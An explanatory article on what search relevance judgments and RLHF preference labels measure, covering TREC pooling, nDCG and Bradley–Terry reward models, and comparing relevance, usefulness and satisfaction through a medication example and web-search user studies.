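# Relevance, Usefulness and Satisfaction: What Human Preference Labels Measure

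## What are relevance judgments and preference labels?

A relevance judgment records one person's view of how well a document answers a search query. A preference label records one person's view of which of two answers to the same question is better. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, use relevance judgments mainly to compare search engines. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use preference labels to train those models.

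Retrieval researchers have argued since the 1950s about what relevance judgments measure. A document can match the subject of a query without helping the person searching, and that person can be satisfied with a search that did not help. Researchers therefore separate topical relevance, usefulness and satisfaction. Preference labels raise the same problem because they record which answer someone picked but not why. Someone who picks answer A over answer B may be responding to its practical value or only to its style.

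### How a test collection works

Search researchers usually compare systems on a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of search needs, and judgments of which documents satisfy each need. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) traces the design to Cyril Cleverdon's Cranfield experiments of the 1960s. Many later collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1992.

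Work begins with a topic, TREC's term for a written search need. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reprints one from 2004 titled "Black Bear Attacks". Its description covers how often black bears attack and why, and a further paragraph specifies that documents about what wildlife officials do to prevent attacks are also relevant. The organisers send the topics to research teams, and each team's system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic, often as many as 1,000.

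Nobody can read a whole modern collection for every topic. NIST therefore merges the top documents from each team's list into one set without duplicates, called the pool, and an assessor judges each document in it. The usual scoring software counts unjudged documents as irrelevant, so a new system can lose points for finding relevant documents that no earlier system found. Even with pooling, Soboroff estimates that judging a typical track (one TREC task in one year) takes six contractors two to four weeks.

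NIST's *Data* (2000), the web page that accompanies the English judgments, instructs assessors to imagine writing a report on the topic and to judge a document relevant if they would use information from it in that report. Each judgment is yes or no, and one relevant passage is enough to make a long document relevant.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Indicators of IR Performance*, objected that such a low threshold gives a system equal credit for an excellent document and a marginal one. Many collections now use grades. In the *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025), a passage gets a 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, and a 2 if it has some answer that is unclear or buried in other material. It gets a 1 if it seems related to the query but does not answer it, and a 0 if it is unrelated.

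Other tracks define relevance levels differently. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from 0 to 4 for long requests that the organisers had split into sub-questions. A passage that covers one sub-question earns a 2, two or three earn a 3, and four or more earn a 4. A passage that answers only one sub-question therefore cannot score above 2, however good the answer is. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), assessors choose among four levels and separate documents that are merely on topic from irrelevant ones, but the published file gives both zero points.

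### From grades to a score

A metric turns the grades into a score for each system. The simplest is precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, which ignores both the order of the list and any difference between a 2 and a 3. Järvelin and Kekäläinen designed discounted cumulative gain (DCG) to take account of both. Each document contributes a gain that depends on its grade, and the metric divides that gain by a number that grows with rank, because a user is less likely to reach a document further down. In the form now common in web search:

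DCG = sum over the list of (2^grade − 1) / log₂(rank + 1)

Suppose a topic has three documents, with grades 3, 2 and 0, and two systems return them in different orders.

| Rank | Divisor | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | grade 3: 7 / 1.00 = 7.00 | grade 0: 0 |
| 2 | 1.58 | grade 0: 0 | grade 2: 3 / 1.58 = 1.89 |
| 3 | 2.00 | grade 2: 3 / 2.00 = 1.50 | grade 3: 7 / 2.00 = 3.50 |
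| DCG | | 8.50 | 5.39 |

The best possible order (3, 2, 0) would give a DCG of 8.89. Dividing each system's DCG by 8.89 gives its normalised DCG (nDCG), which runs from 0 to 1. System X has an nDCG of 0.96 and System Y has 0.61, but both have a precision of two thirds.

These scores depend on the formula's conventions as well as on the assessor. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original formula uses the grade itself as the gain and applies no discount until after rank 2. For the same lists and grades, it gives 0.85 and 0.78, which narrows the gap between the systems from 0.35 to 0.07. Researchers average the scores over all topics to get one figure per system. In the 2025 track that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, teams submitted 46 ranked-list runs, whose average nDCG over the first 30 results ranged from 0.26 to 0.69 on the 22 requests that NIST assessors judged.

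### How preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels to train a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

Developers start with a model that can only continue text, and train it on example questions and answers until it responds like an assistant. They then collect preferences by having annotators choose between two candidate answers to a prompt. Lambert illustrates differences of style with a person who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt answer tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one begins with sympathy, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. If an annotator picks the warmer answer, the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the chosen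 answer and the rejected answer. The row doesn't include the annotator's reason, so nobody can tell from it whether the sympathy or the advice led to the choice.

The next step is to fit a reward model to many such rows. This is usually a copy of the assistant model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. To connect rewards with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers one item to another:

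P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Suppose the reward model currently gives the warm answer 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a judge will choose the warm answer with probability 0.73.

Training compares that prediction with the label. The penalty, or loss, is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator chose. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the annotator chose the warm answer, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the annotator chose the blunt one. In the second case, the two rewards are adjusted more. Each adjustment raises the reward of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It also changes the rewards of other answers with similar features, because the model scores them with the same parameters.

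If 100 annotators judge this pair and 73 choose the warm answer, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the rewards is about 1, because the formula then predicts 73 percent. The fitted gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose an answer, not how much better off the answer would leave anyone. A trivial advantage that every annotator notices produces a wider gap than a serious one that half of them miss.

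*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the reward as representing whatever aspects of an answer the annotators used when they chose. It states that the formula does not assume human values form a single scale.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to read these answers. Lambert notes that developers also have to restrain the optimisation, because the reward is only a proxy for what they want. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the same kind of labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages, which include the initial training on example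 answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where software can check the result.

### What the two procedures have in common

In both procedures, the person who judges is often not the person who needed the information. TREC's traditional method comes fairly close to a first-party judgment because the assessor who judges the documents also invented the topic, but Soboroff points out that the assessor is still predicting what would go into a report that nobody will write. Other collections are further from first-party judgment. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) reports that the organisers gave teams 200 queries and NIST selected 43 of them for judging in each task. The passage queries in that line of work come from Bing's search logs, so the people who typed them had no part in the grading. For the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues had software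 compose each request from a cluster of related queries, so no single person ever had the question. Annotators of AI answers also often judge replies to prompts that someone else wrote.

A judge in that position has to fill in the missing purpose, with limited help from the instructions. For example, an article on grizzly attacks may or may not be relevant to the black bear topic. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* notes that the topic's author might have wanted bears in general, or only black bears, or might not have known the difference. Some organisers supply a purpose instead. For *NeuCLIRTech* (2026), a collection of scientific abstracts, assessors imagined they were writing the related-work section of a paper and asked themselves whether they would plan to read each document to cite it. That question is closer to usefulness than one about subject matter, though the task is still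 imaginary. Preference annotators face a similar gap when the instructions ask for the more "helpful" answer, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that cultural context and time pressure also shape their choices.

Both procedures also produce a single number that is safe to compare only within the same test collection or prompt. If one system has an nDCG of 0.6 on one test collection and another has 0.7 on a different one, we can't tell which system is better, because the documents and topic difficulty differ. Similarly, only the difference r_A − r_B enters the Bradley–Terry formula, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore give no direct evidence on whether an answer with a reward of 1.5 to one question is better than an answer with a reward of 0.5 to another.

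The labels themselves are less alike. Each relevance grade has a description, so an assessor can grade a document as poor regardless of how it compares with others. A forced choice between two answers records only which one the assessor preferred, even if both are bad.

### Reliability and validity

In test and survey design, a construct is the property that a measurement is meant to capture. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same result. Validity is the degree to which the measurement captures the construct. Reliability is much easier to check than validity because it only takes a second set of judgments, and there are several statistics for measuring it.

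Suppose two assessors judge the same 100 documents. Both accept the same 20 and reject the same 60, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80 percent of the documents, but most of that agreement is on documents they both rejected. Overlap ignores those documents and divides the number that both accept by the number that at least one accepts, which gives 20/40, or 0.5. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. Two people who each accepted 30 documents at random would agree on 58 percent of the 100 on average. Kappa divides the assessors' improvement over that figure by the largest possible improvement, which gives (80 − 58) / (100 − 58), or 0.52. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

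Correlation suits ratings on a scale. It runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, such as ratings of usefulness and satisfaction for the same searches. Kendall's tau compares two rankings, such as the rankings of search systems based on two assessors' judgments. It is the number of pairs of systems that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems form six pairs, so if the rankings disagree about one pair, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

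Labels can score high on all of these and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose two annotators compare ten pairs of answers to tax questions and are told to choose the more helpful answer in each pair. Neither knows tax law, and both pick whichever answer sounds more confident. They agree on all ten pairs, for a kappa of 1. In four of the pairs, the more confident answer is wrong, and a taxpayer who followed it would file the wrong form. The labels are an excellent measure of confident tone, but they identify the more useful answer only six times out of ten, slightly better than chance. A reward model trained on enough labels like these would learn to reward confidence.

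Repeating the exercise with the same two annotators would not reveal the problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Position* about the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. An annotator who always reads it as "informative" gives the same answers each time and passes any test of consistency. To find the mismatch, researchers have to ask annotators how they understood the instruction, or analyse whether different groups respond to the same items differently. In the tax example, they could also check which answers led people to the right form.

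## What is the difference between relevance, usefulness and satisfaction?

An answer is topically relevant if it is about the same subject as the question. It is useful if it helps the person with what they are trying to do. Satisfaction is how content the person says they are with the answer.

Suppose a woman takes two tablets for high blood pressure, lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide. Her back hurts, and she asks a chatbot whether she can safely take ibuprofen. Lisinopril belongs to a class of drugs called ACE inhibitors, and hydrochlorothiazide is a diuretic, or water tablet. Adding ibuprofen to that pair can injure the kidneys and can also weaken the tablets' effect on blood pressure. She might get any of these replies:

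- an accurate 900-word essay on ibuprofen and blood pressure, which covers the classes of tablet that interact with ibuprofen but never mentions hers by name
- a short answer advising her not to take ibuprofen with lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide, because of the risk to her kidneys, and to ask a pharmacist about paracetamol
- a warm reassurance that plenty of people with high blood pressure take ibuprofen and that she will be fine

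| Reply | Topical relevance | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | High | Low, unless she knows which classes her tablets belong to | Probably modest |
| Short answer | High | High | Uncertain, since she was hoping to take the ibuprofen |
| Reassurance | High | Negative, because acting on it could harm her | Probably high at first |

The essay is topically relevant but little else. The short answer is useful, and the reassurance is satisfying but less useful. All three are on topic, so an assessor who checked only the subject could not tell them apart. Researchers took several decades to distinguish relevance, usefulness and satisfaction, and have since measured how often they diverge in real searches.

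### Subject relevance and user relevance

Saracevic (2007), in the review *Relevance*, credits Brian Vickery with first recognising that relevance takes more than one form, in two papers from a 1958 conference on scientific information in the United States. The papers were published in 1959.

One form of relevance concerns subjects. In *The Structure of Information Retrieval Systems*, Vickery left it to the designer to decide how far relevance should extend from the subject a person asks for. A system could also return documents on broader subjects, narrower ones, or "coordinate" ones that fall under the same broader heading. If someone asks about ibuprofen and blood pressure, a broader subject would be painkillers and blood pressure, a narrower one ibuprofen with lisinopril, and a coordinate one naproxen (a similar painkiller) and blood pressure.

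The other form concerns users. Vickery, in *Subject Analysis for Information Retrieval*, asked how finely an index should distinguish between subjects. The destruction of bacteria by dyestuffs differs from the destruction of dyestuffs by bacteria, but someone who asks for one may find documents on the other relevant. Vickery called the deciding test "user relevance" and argued that only studying how people use the system could settle the question. In an early proposal to train a search system on its users' judgments, he imagined a machine that would retrieve documents several levels broader and narrower than the request, count those that users rejected, and stop searching the levels they kept rejecting.

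Vickery's user relevance still differs from usefulness. Users in his scheme decide which neighbouring subjects are worth retrieving, but nobody asks them whether a document helped them do anything.

### Relevance as a logical relation

William Cooper (1971) offered a definition that does not depend on subjects at all. His "logical relevance" applies most simply to a system that stores sentences and answers yes-or-no questions. The ibuprofen question becomes a pair of statements, "She can safely take ibuprofen" and "She cannot safely take ibuprofen". A stored sentence is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of sentences that entails one of the two. A set is minimal if removing any sentence breaks the proof. If we simplify the medical advice into a strict rule, one such set is:

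1. Nobody who takes an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic can safely take ibuprofen.
2. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor.
3. Hydrochlorothiazide is a diuretic.
4. She takes lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide.

Together these entail that she cannot safely take ibuprofen. Sentences 2 and 3 count as relevant even though neither mentions ibuprofen. A sentence about which company developed ibuprofen is on topic but does not count as relevant, because the proof works without it. A document is relevant if it contains at least one relevant sentence.

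This definition captures what bears on an answer, but all three replies meet it. The essay qualifies because it contains something like sentence 1, even if the woman doesn't know what an ACE inhibitor is. The reassurance qualifies because "you will be fine" entails that she can safely take the drug, and the definition does not require the stored sentences to be true.

In *Situational Relevance* (1973), Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who taught at Berkeley's library school, built on Cooper's work. According to White's *Patrick Wilson*, he replaced strict proof with evidence that makes a belief more or less probable. He also tied relevance to a person's concerns, which are matters where the person prefers one state of affairs to another. An interest, by contrast, is only curiosity. The woman may be curious about how ibuprofen works without preferring that it work one way or another, but she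 does have a preference about her kidneys.

White adapts one of Wilson's examples, in which a bank customer believes that their balance is at least $150 and would prefer it not to be lower. A statement confirming this would be directly relevant, because it answers the question the customer cares about. News that their $175 cheque has bounced would be indirectly relevant, because the customer can infer that the belief is probably false. In the ibuprofen case, the short answer is directly relevant, and a blood test showing poor kidney function would be indirectly relevant.

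Wilson regarded all this as logic rather than psychology. The bounced cheque bears on the balance even if the customer ignores the bank's alerts, and the warning about ibuprofen bears on the woman's concern even if it annoys her and she closes the page. By his definition, a person needs a piece of information if they would make a worse decision without it, whatever they want, so the woman needs the warning. The reassurance meets no need, because Wilson did not count false statements as information in the strict sense.

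Wilson's account comes close to treating usefulness as separate from anyone's feelings, and he was wary of satisfaction, writing that it is "not obvious that their satisfaction should be the goal of the system". White illustrates the problem with satisfaction using Wilson's own advice that anyone who reads only one book on India should read Nehru's *The Discovery of India*. A reader who enjoys the book and learns from it has not proved the advice right, because another book might have been better. The drawback of Wilson's approach is that nobody can judge an answer's usefulness from the reader's reaction alone. Someone has to know which tablets the woman takes and what would happen if she took the ibuprofen.

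### Asking users what a result was worth

Cooper took a very different view in *On Selecting a Measure of Retrieval Effectiveness* (1973). He argued that a user's own estimate of how much a system's output was worth to them would be close to an ideal measure of retrieval, if anyone could quantify it properly. He described a procedure for eliciting such estimates, but conceded that it was impractical and outlined simpler substitutes. He thought the quality of a substitute depended on how plausible its simplifying assumptions were. *Information Retrieval*, an overview article on information scientist Dagobert Soergel's website, also suggests measuring utility in money, by asking how much finding a document is worth to the user.

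However, the woman's estimate depends on when she makes it. Right after reading the replies, she might value the reassurance more than the warning. If she took the ibuprofen and had kidney trouble a week later, she would value the warning more. Her first estimate would mostly reflect satisfaction and her second would be closer to usefulness, even though she would be answering the same question both times.

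### Relevance as a change in what someone thinks

In *Psychological relevance and information science*, Harter (1992) applied to retrieval a theory that Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson had developed to explain how listeners interpret everyday speech. In their theory, an input is more relevant to a person the more it changes what they think and the less effort it takes to process. According to Saracevic, Harter emphatically rejected topical relevance.

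Unlike subject matching, the theory explains why the short answer is more relevant than the essay. The short answer lets the woman reach the same conclusion with much less effort, because she doesn't need to find out which classes her tablets belong to or read sections that don't apply to her.

The reassurance is a problem for Harter, however, because it also changes her mind, from worried to unworried, and takes almost no effort to read. If relevance is whatever causes a cognitive change, the reassurance is highly relevant. Sperber and Wilson's later formulation refers to *positive* cognitive effects, which might rule out a false belief. But then someone has to check the belief against the pharmacology, and relevance no longer depends only on her thoughts. Saracevic's more basic complaint is that by 2007 nobody had tested either Sperber and Wilson's theory or Harter's version of it.

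### Saracevic's five kinds

By 2007 the literature contained a long list of named relevances. Saracevic condensed it to five, each of which relates information to something different.

| Kind | Relates information to | Criterion | Question in the ibuprofen case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, or algorithmic | The query, as a system processes it | How effectively the system infers relevance, compared with other systems | Did the search return the right pages for her words? |
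| Topical, or subject | The subject of the query | Aboutness | Is this about ibuprofen and blood pressure? |
| Cognitive, or pertinence | The user's state of knowledge | Informativeness, novelty, quality, fit with what the user knows | Can she follow it, and does she learn anything? |
| Situational, or utility | The task or problem at hand | Usefulness in a decision, reduction of uncertainty | Does it help her decide whether to take the ibuprofen? |
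| Affective | The user's goals, emotions and motivations | Satisfaction, success, accomplishment | Does she get what she was hoping for? |

Situational relevance is another name for usefulness, and satisfaction is one of the criteria for affective relevance. Cognitive relevance is easy to confuse with usefulness, but the essay could be cognitively relevant without being useful. The woman could understand all of it and learn a good deal about ibuprofen, yet still not know whether to take any.

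### Judging a whole search by its usefulness

Most of these definitions apply to one document or answer at a time, but people often need several steps to get something done. *Usefulness as the criterion for evaluation of interactive information retrieval* (Cole, Liu, Belkin and colleagues, 2009) therefore proposed evaluating the entire search. Its example is a man who wants to choose some hybrid cars to inspect at local dealers. He looks for information, reads it, compares models and decides which dealers to visit. Along the way he shortlists one car, then removes it when he finds another that is better in every respect. Shortlisting the first car achieved his immediate goal but didn't advance the final decision.

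In such cases, Cole and colleagues would ask how useful the whole search was for the main task, how well each step met its own immediate goal, and how much each step contributed to the main task. The woman's main task is to relieve her back pain without harming herself. One step might be to find out what kind of drug lisinopril is. A page that lists it as an ACE inhibitor completes that step, but it helps with the main task only if she then connects ACE inhibitors with ibuprofen.

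Cole and colleagues argue that usefulness suits this purpose better than relevance because people can judge the usefulness of a process or a whole session, as well as that of a document's content. They contrast it with a version of discounted cumulative gain for several queries in a row, which adds up the relevance of the results at each step but doesn't measure whether they fit together to complete the task.

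They still think relevance matters when someone's immediate goal is to gather documents on a subject, because a document is then useful if it is about that subject. If the woman were a student collecting material for a report on ibuprofen and blood pressure, the essay would be the most useful of the three replies, so an answer's usefulness depends on the task.

The proposal requires a task whose completion someone can measure. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that specific measures are hard to find, and they leave the question of which ones matter to experiments. For the car search, they suggest measures including correctness, the number of steps and the time taken, which can give different results. The reassurance would score very well on steps and time, because the woman would reach a decision in seconds, and only a check of correctness would reveal the harm.

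### Does a useful answer have to be on topic?

Researchers disagree about whether topical relevance is the foundation of the other kinds. Saracevic describes a scheme, proposed by Soergel in 1994, in which a document is topically relevant if it can help answer the user's question. It is pertinent if it is also appropriate for that user, who must be able to understand and apply it. It has utility if it is pertinent and gives the user something new. Under this scheme, every useful document is topically relevant.

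Harter and Rebecca Green both disagreed, and gave examples of useful documents that were off topic. Harter showed how articles on other subjects bore on problems that interested him. Green, working with Carol Bean, used a religious thematic guide and the passages it refers readers to. Patrick Wilson's example was a linguistics paper on misleading metaphors that helped him understand problems in information science. He doubted that any chain of cross-references in a subject index could have led him to it.

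These examples come from people who already knew that the documents were useful, so they don't show how common such documents are. White reports that Eugene Garfield, who proposed a citation index for science in 1955, looked up 23 papers that cited a classic article on the "general adaptation syndrome" and found none of them under "Adaptation" in the main medical index. The sample is small and a citation is only rough evidence of usefulness, but the result suggests that subject headings miss many of the connections researchers make. The strongest evidence comes from Don Swanson and Neil Smalheiser, who used only the published literature to link areas of medicine that nobody had connected before. Saracevic reports that clinical testing later confirmed the links.

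Suppose the woman with the sore back has a letter from a clinic about her poor kidney function, with no mention of ibuprofen or blood pressure. If "on topic" means having the same subject as the question, the letter is off topic, even though it gives her a strong reason to avoid ibuprofen. On that definition, Harter and Green are right and Soergel's scheme fails.

Soergel's definition is broader. In *Information Retrieval*, a document is topically relevant if someone can use it, "possibly in combination with other information", to derive an answer or perform a task. The clinic letter meets this definition. In an example the article takes from interviews with Holocaust survivors, a researcher studying relations between Jews and non-Jews would want the story in which a survivor recalls that their mother often talked to the neighbours, even though the story does not contain the words of the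 query. Huang and Soergel later argued, in *An evidence perspective on topical relevance types*, that the common view wrongly reduces topical relevance to topic matching. They distinguished four types, including direct and indirect, by the role a piece of information plays in an argument.

The two sides are therefore partly using the same word to mean different things. The off-topic examples refute the claim that useful documents must share the question's subject, but not Soergel's broader claim. That claim is close to true by definition, because "topically relevant" now covers almost anything that could help. It is also much harder for a third party to apply. A pharmacist would see at once that the clinic letter matters, but an assessor with no medical knowledge might not. Saracevic suggests that people with little expertise tend to judge relevance by matching words, much as a simple search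 engine does.

Soergel's inner layers can exclude useful documents. The woman might not understand a technical kidney report, but it could still be useful to her if she showed it to a pharmacist who does. The novelty requirement is also too strict if it means new facts. If she already suspects that ibuprofen is a bad idea, a second source that agrees could persuade her not to take it. Wilson allowed for this by counting information as significant when it changes a person's confidence, or when it reports no change where they had expected one.

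Harter goes too far in the other direction by rejecting topicality. When someone asks a direct question, most useful answers will be on its subject, so checking the subject is an easy way to discard bad answers, though it will occasionally discard a good one. For example, asking the woman whether she also had numbness in her groin or legs would not address her question about ibuprofen, but it could be the most useful reply, since back pain with those symptoms can be an emergency.

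### Is satisfaction only a by-product?

If the only purpose of a search is to help someone with a task, satisfaction is a side effect of getting that help. Saracevic suggests that affective relevance may instead underlie the other kinds of relevance, particularly situational relevance.

A reasonable argument for this is that usefulness depends on a person's goals, which come from what they want and fear. The woman has a problem to solve only because her back hurts and she doesn't want to damage her health. If she had asked out of curiosity after reading the packet, the essay might have suited her well.

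That argument works for motives, but it doesn't show that satisfaction underlies usefulness. Saracevic's affective category includes both the motives a person has before reading an answer and the satisfaction they feel afterwards. It also groups satisfaction with success and accomplishment, although the reassurance would satisfy the woman without giving her either. Her fear of harm helps determine which answer is useful, but her pleasure at being told not to worry doesn't change what the drug does to her kidneys.

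Erica Cosijn and Peter Ingwersen (2000) treated affective relevance as a dimension, like time, that runs through every other kind of relevance except algorithmic relevance, rather than as a separate kind. If they are right, people's feelings may influence their judgments even when the question is about something else. The woman might rate the reassurance as clearer and more helpful than the warning partly because it was kind, and asking her to rate helpfulness and satisfaction separately might not remove the effect.

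Sometimes, though, satisfaction is part of the task because the person needs peace of mind. Suppose the woman took a single ibuprofen tablet last night, feels well, and is too worried about it to sleep. One tablet is unlikely to have harmed her, so an answer that explains this and advises her not to take more would be useful largely because it calms her down.

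## How closely do the three agree when they are measured on the same searches?

In web search, relevance, usefulness and satisfaction tend to be positively correlated, but how strongly depends heavily on who judges them. Searchers' usefulness ratings correlate strongly with their own relevance grades but only weakly with relevance grades from outsiders.

### Outside assessors and searchers

*When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?* (Mao et al., 2016) collected all three kinds of judgment on the same searches. In a laboratory, 29 undergraduates worked on 12 search tasks from a TREC track, such as finding the restrictions on checked and carry-on baggage for a flight to the United States. After each task, they rated the usefulness of every page they had opened on a scale of 1 to 4, and their satisfaction with each query and with the whole task on a scale of 1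 to 5.

Nine outside assessors then graded the pages for relevance on a four-level scale. Three of them judged each pair of query and page, without seeing the task behind the search. The researchers excluded three tasks with unreliable judgments and four students who had rushed their searches, which left 25 students, nine tasks and 1,512 clicks.

*Understanding Web Search Satisfaction in a Heterogeneous Environment*, Liu's detailed talk on the experiment, reports a correlation of 0.332 between the assessors' relevance grades and the students' usefulness ratings, so one rating accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in the other. The assessors called only 4.3 percent of the opened pages irrelevant, while the students called 32.3 percent not useful at all. Even among pages with the second-highest relevance grade, 29.3 percent were useless to the student who opened them.

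The researchers examined the mismatches to find their causes. Some relevant pages repeated what the student had already read. The student visited others only briefly, so may have read them less carefully than the assessor did. In those cases the rating measures what the student got from the page, which may be less than the page contained.

In the opposite mismatch, where a useful page got a low relevance grade, the page usually suited the task better than the query. In the baggage task, a page about checked bags would match the query "carry-on baggage liquids" poorly but answer the other half of the student's question.

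Such pages were rare, and Mao and colleagues concluded that high relevance is necessary for high usefulness but not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker, because students rated only the pages they had opened, and only about 65 of their clicks led to pages that assessors called irrelevant. Students may have skipped pages that would have helped them because the titles looked off-topic. Harter and Green described useful off-topic documents, but this experiment can't establish how common they are.

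### Which ratings track satisfaction?

Students rated their satisfaction once per query but might have opened several pages, so the researchers had to combine the page ratings into one number. They tried several methods, applying each separately to the students' usefulness ratings and the assessors' relevance grades. They also calculated ordinary DCG for the top five results, whether or not the student had opened them. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the students' satisfaction.

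| Measure | Using students' usefulness ratings | Using assessors' relevance grades |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rating among opened pages | 0.751 | 0.563 |
| Average rating of opened pages | 0.733 | 0.551 |
| Discounted sum over opened pages | 0.724 | 0.498 |
| Plain sum over opened pages | 0.572 | 0.425 |
| DCG of the top five results | not available | 0.295 |

The measures behind the 0.295 and 0.751 correlations differ in more than the rating, so the gap between them is not due to usefulness alone. The discounted sum allows a fairer comparison because its formula resembles DCG. With the same relevance grades, counting only the pages that the student opened raises the correlation from 0.295 to 0.498. Replacing relevance with usefulness then raises it to 0.724. Nearly half of this improvement comes from knowing which pages the student opened, and that information isn't available when scoring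 a search engine that nobody has used yet.

The plain sum does worst of the four click-based measures, probably because people also open more pages when the first ones don't help. The sum also does poorly over a whole task, where the total usefulness of all the pages a student opened had a correlation of only 0.110 with satisfaction with the task, against 0.525 for the average per page.

The figures for usefulness may also be too high. Each student rated both usefulness and satisfaction in one sitting, so a good mood or a habit of generous scoring would have raised both ratings.

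### Can outsiders judge usefulness?

Search companies can't ask every user to rate every page, so Mao and colleagues tested whether outsiders could do it instead. Fifteen more assessors saw the task, the student's queries, the pages the student had opened and the time spent on each, then rated each page's usefulness for the task.

The assessors' ratings had a correlation of 0.413 with the students' own, compared with 0.332 for the relevance grades, so the extra information helped a little. The assessors agreed more with one another than with the students. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.530 among themselves and 0.321 with the students. This is possibly because they all read the same log, and may all have taken a quick exit as a sign of a useless page. If so, the shared clue raised their agreement with one another more than their agreement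 with the students.

Usefulness was also less closely linked to satisfaction when outsiders judged it. Their highest usefulness rating among the opened pages correlated with the students' satisfaction at 0.580, barely above the 0.563 for relevance and well below the 0.751 for the students' own usefulness ratings.

The outsiders' ratings did better in a second test. The researchers took 1,455 pairs of queries from the same session in which the student had been more satisfied with one than the other, and checked whether each measure picked the more satisfying query. When each query was again scored by its highest rating, the relevance grades were right 63.2 percent of the time, the outsiders' usefulness ratings 68.1 percent and the students' own 77.9 percent. This comparison removes differences between generous and harsh raters, because both queries in a pair come from the same student.

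When the assessors rated the students' satisfaction directly, their ratings correlated with the students' own at 0.508, less than the 0.580 that the researchers got from the same assessors' page ratings. It may be easier to tell from a log whether a page helped than how the person felt afterwards.

A model estimated usefulness at least as well as the assessors did. It was trained on ratings from other sessions and used signals such as reading time, the page's position in the results and the student's later queries. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.461 with the students' usefulness ratings, and adding the assessors' relevance grades raised this to 0.519.

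### Is the judge or the criterion responsible?

In Mao and colleagues' main comparison, outsiders judged relevance and searchers judged usefulness, so both the judge and the question differed. Jiang, He and Allan (2017), in *Comparing In Situ and Multidimensional Relevance Judgments*, asked searchers to judge both relevance and usefulness.

Twenty-eight students at two American universities each did four search tasks, spending ten minutes on each. They used a system that passed their queries to Google, and made 736 clicks over the 112 sessions. Each time a student returned to the search results from a page, the system asked how much useful information they had got from it. After the session, the student revisited each page for at least 30 seconds, graded its relevance on a TREC scale and rated its usefulness again.

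The relevance grades and the later usefulness ratings correlated at 0.83. Jiang and colleagues suggested that the much lower correlation in the earlier study may be "mostly due to the disparity between searchers and external assessors".

However, the 0.83 probably exaggerates the overlap, because students answered both questions about a page in one sitting and the questions were similar. The second-highest grade on the TREC scale is for a page with "substantial information on the topic", and the usefulness question asked how much useful information the page provided for the task. The correlation fell to 0.63 when the same relevance grades were compared with the usefulness ratings students gave during the search. That is still nearly twice the earlier study's figure, and not far below 0.72, the correlation between the students' usefulness ratings during the search and those they gave afterwards.

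The studies also differ in what the judges knew. Jiang and colleagues' students knew the whole task when they graded relevance, while Mao and colleagues' relevance assessors saw only a query. The fifteen assessors who read the session logs help to separate the effect of what the judge knew from the effect of who the judge was.

| Judgment | Judge | Correlation with searchers' usefulness ratings |
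|---|---|---|
| Relevance, from the query and page alone | Outsiders (Mao and colleagues) | 0.33 |
| Usefulness, with the task and session log | Outsiders (Mao and colleagues) | 0.41 |
| Relevance, after the search | The searcher (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.63 with ratings during the search, 0.83 with ratings after it |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different people, tasks, scales and types of correlation. Mao and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. *5 − 4 ≠ 4 − 3* (Liu and Han, 2023) questions that assumption for satisfaction grades. Jiang and colleagues' 0.83 is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the ratings. Still, telling outsiders the task and asking them about usefulness closed only a small part of the gap, so the gap probably depends more on who is judging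 than on what they are told or asked.

Searchers also disagree with one another, so outsiders' disagreement with them doesn't mean that outsiders are bad at the job. Four students worked on each of Jiang and colleagues' tasks. When two of them rated the same page on the seven-point usefulness scale, their later ratings were identical in 29.9 percent of cases and within one point in 60.7 percent. Two people with the same task can need different things from a page if one has already read something similar or knows the subject better. An outsider's rating may accurately reflect how useful the page would have been to that outsider.

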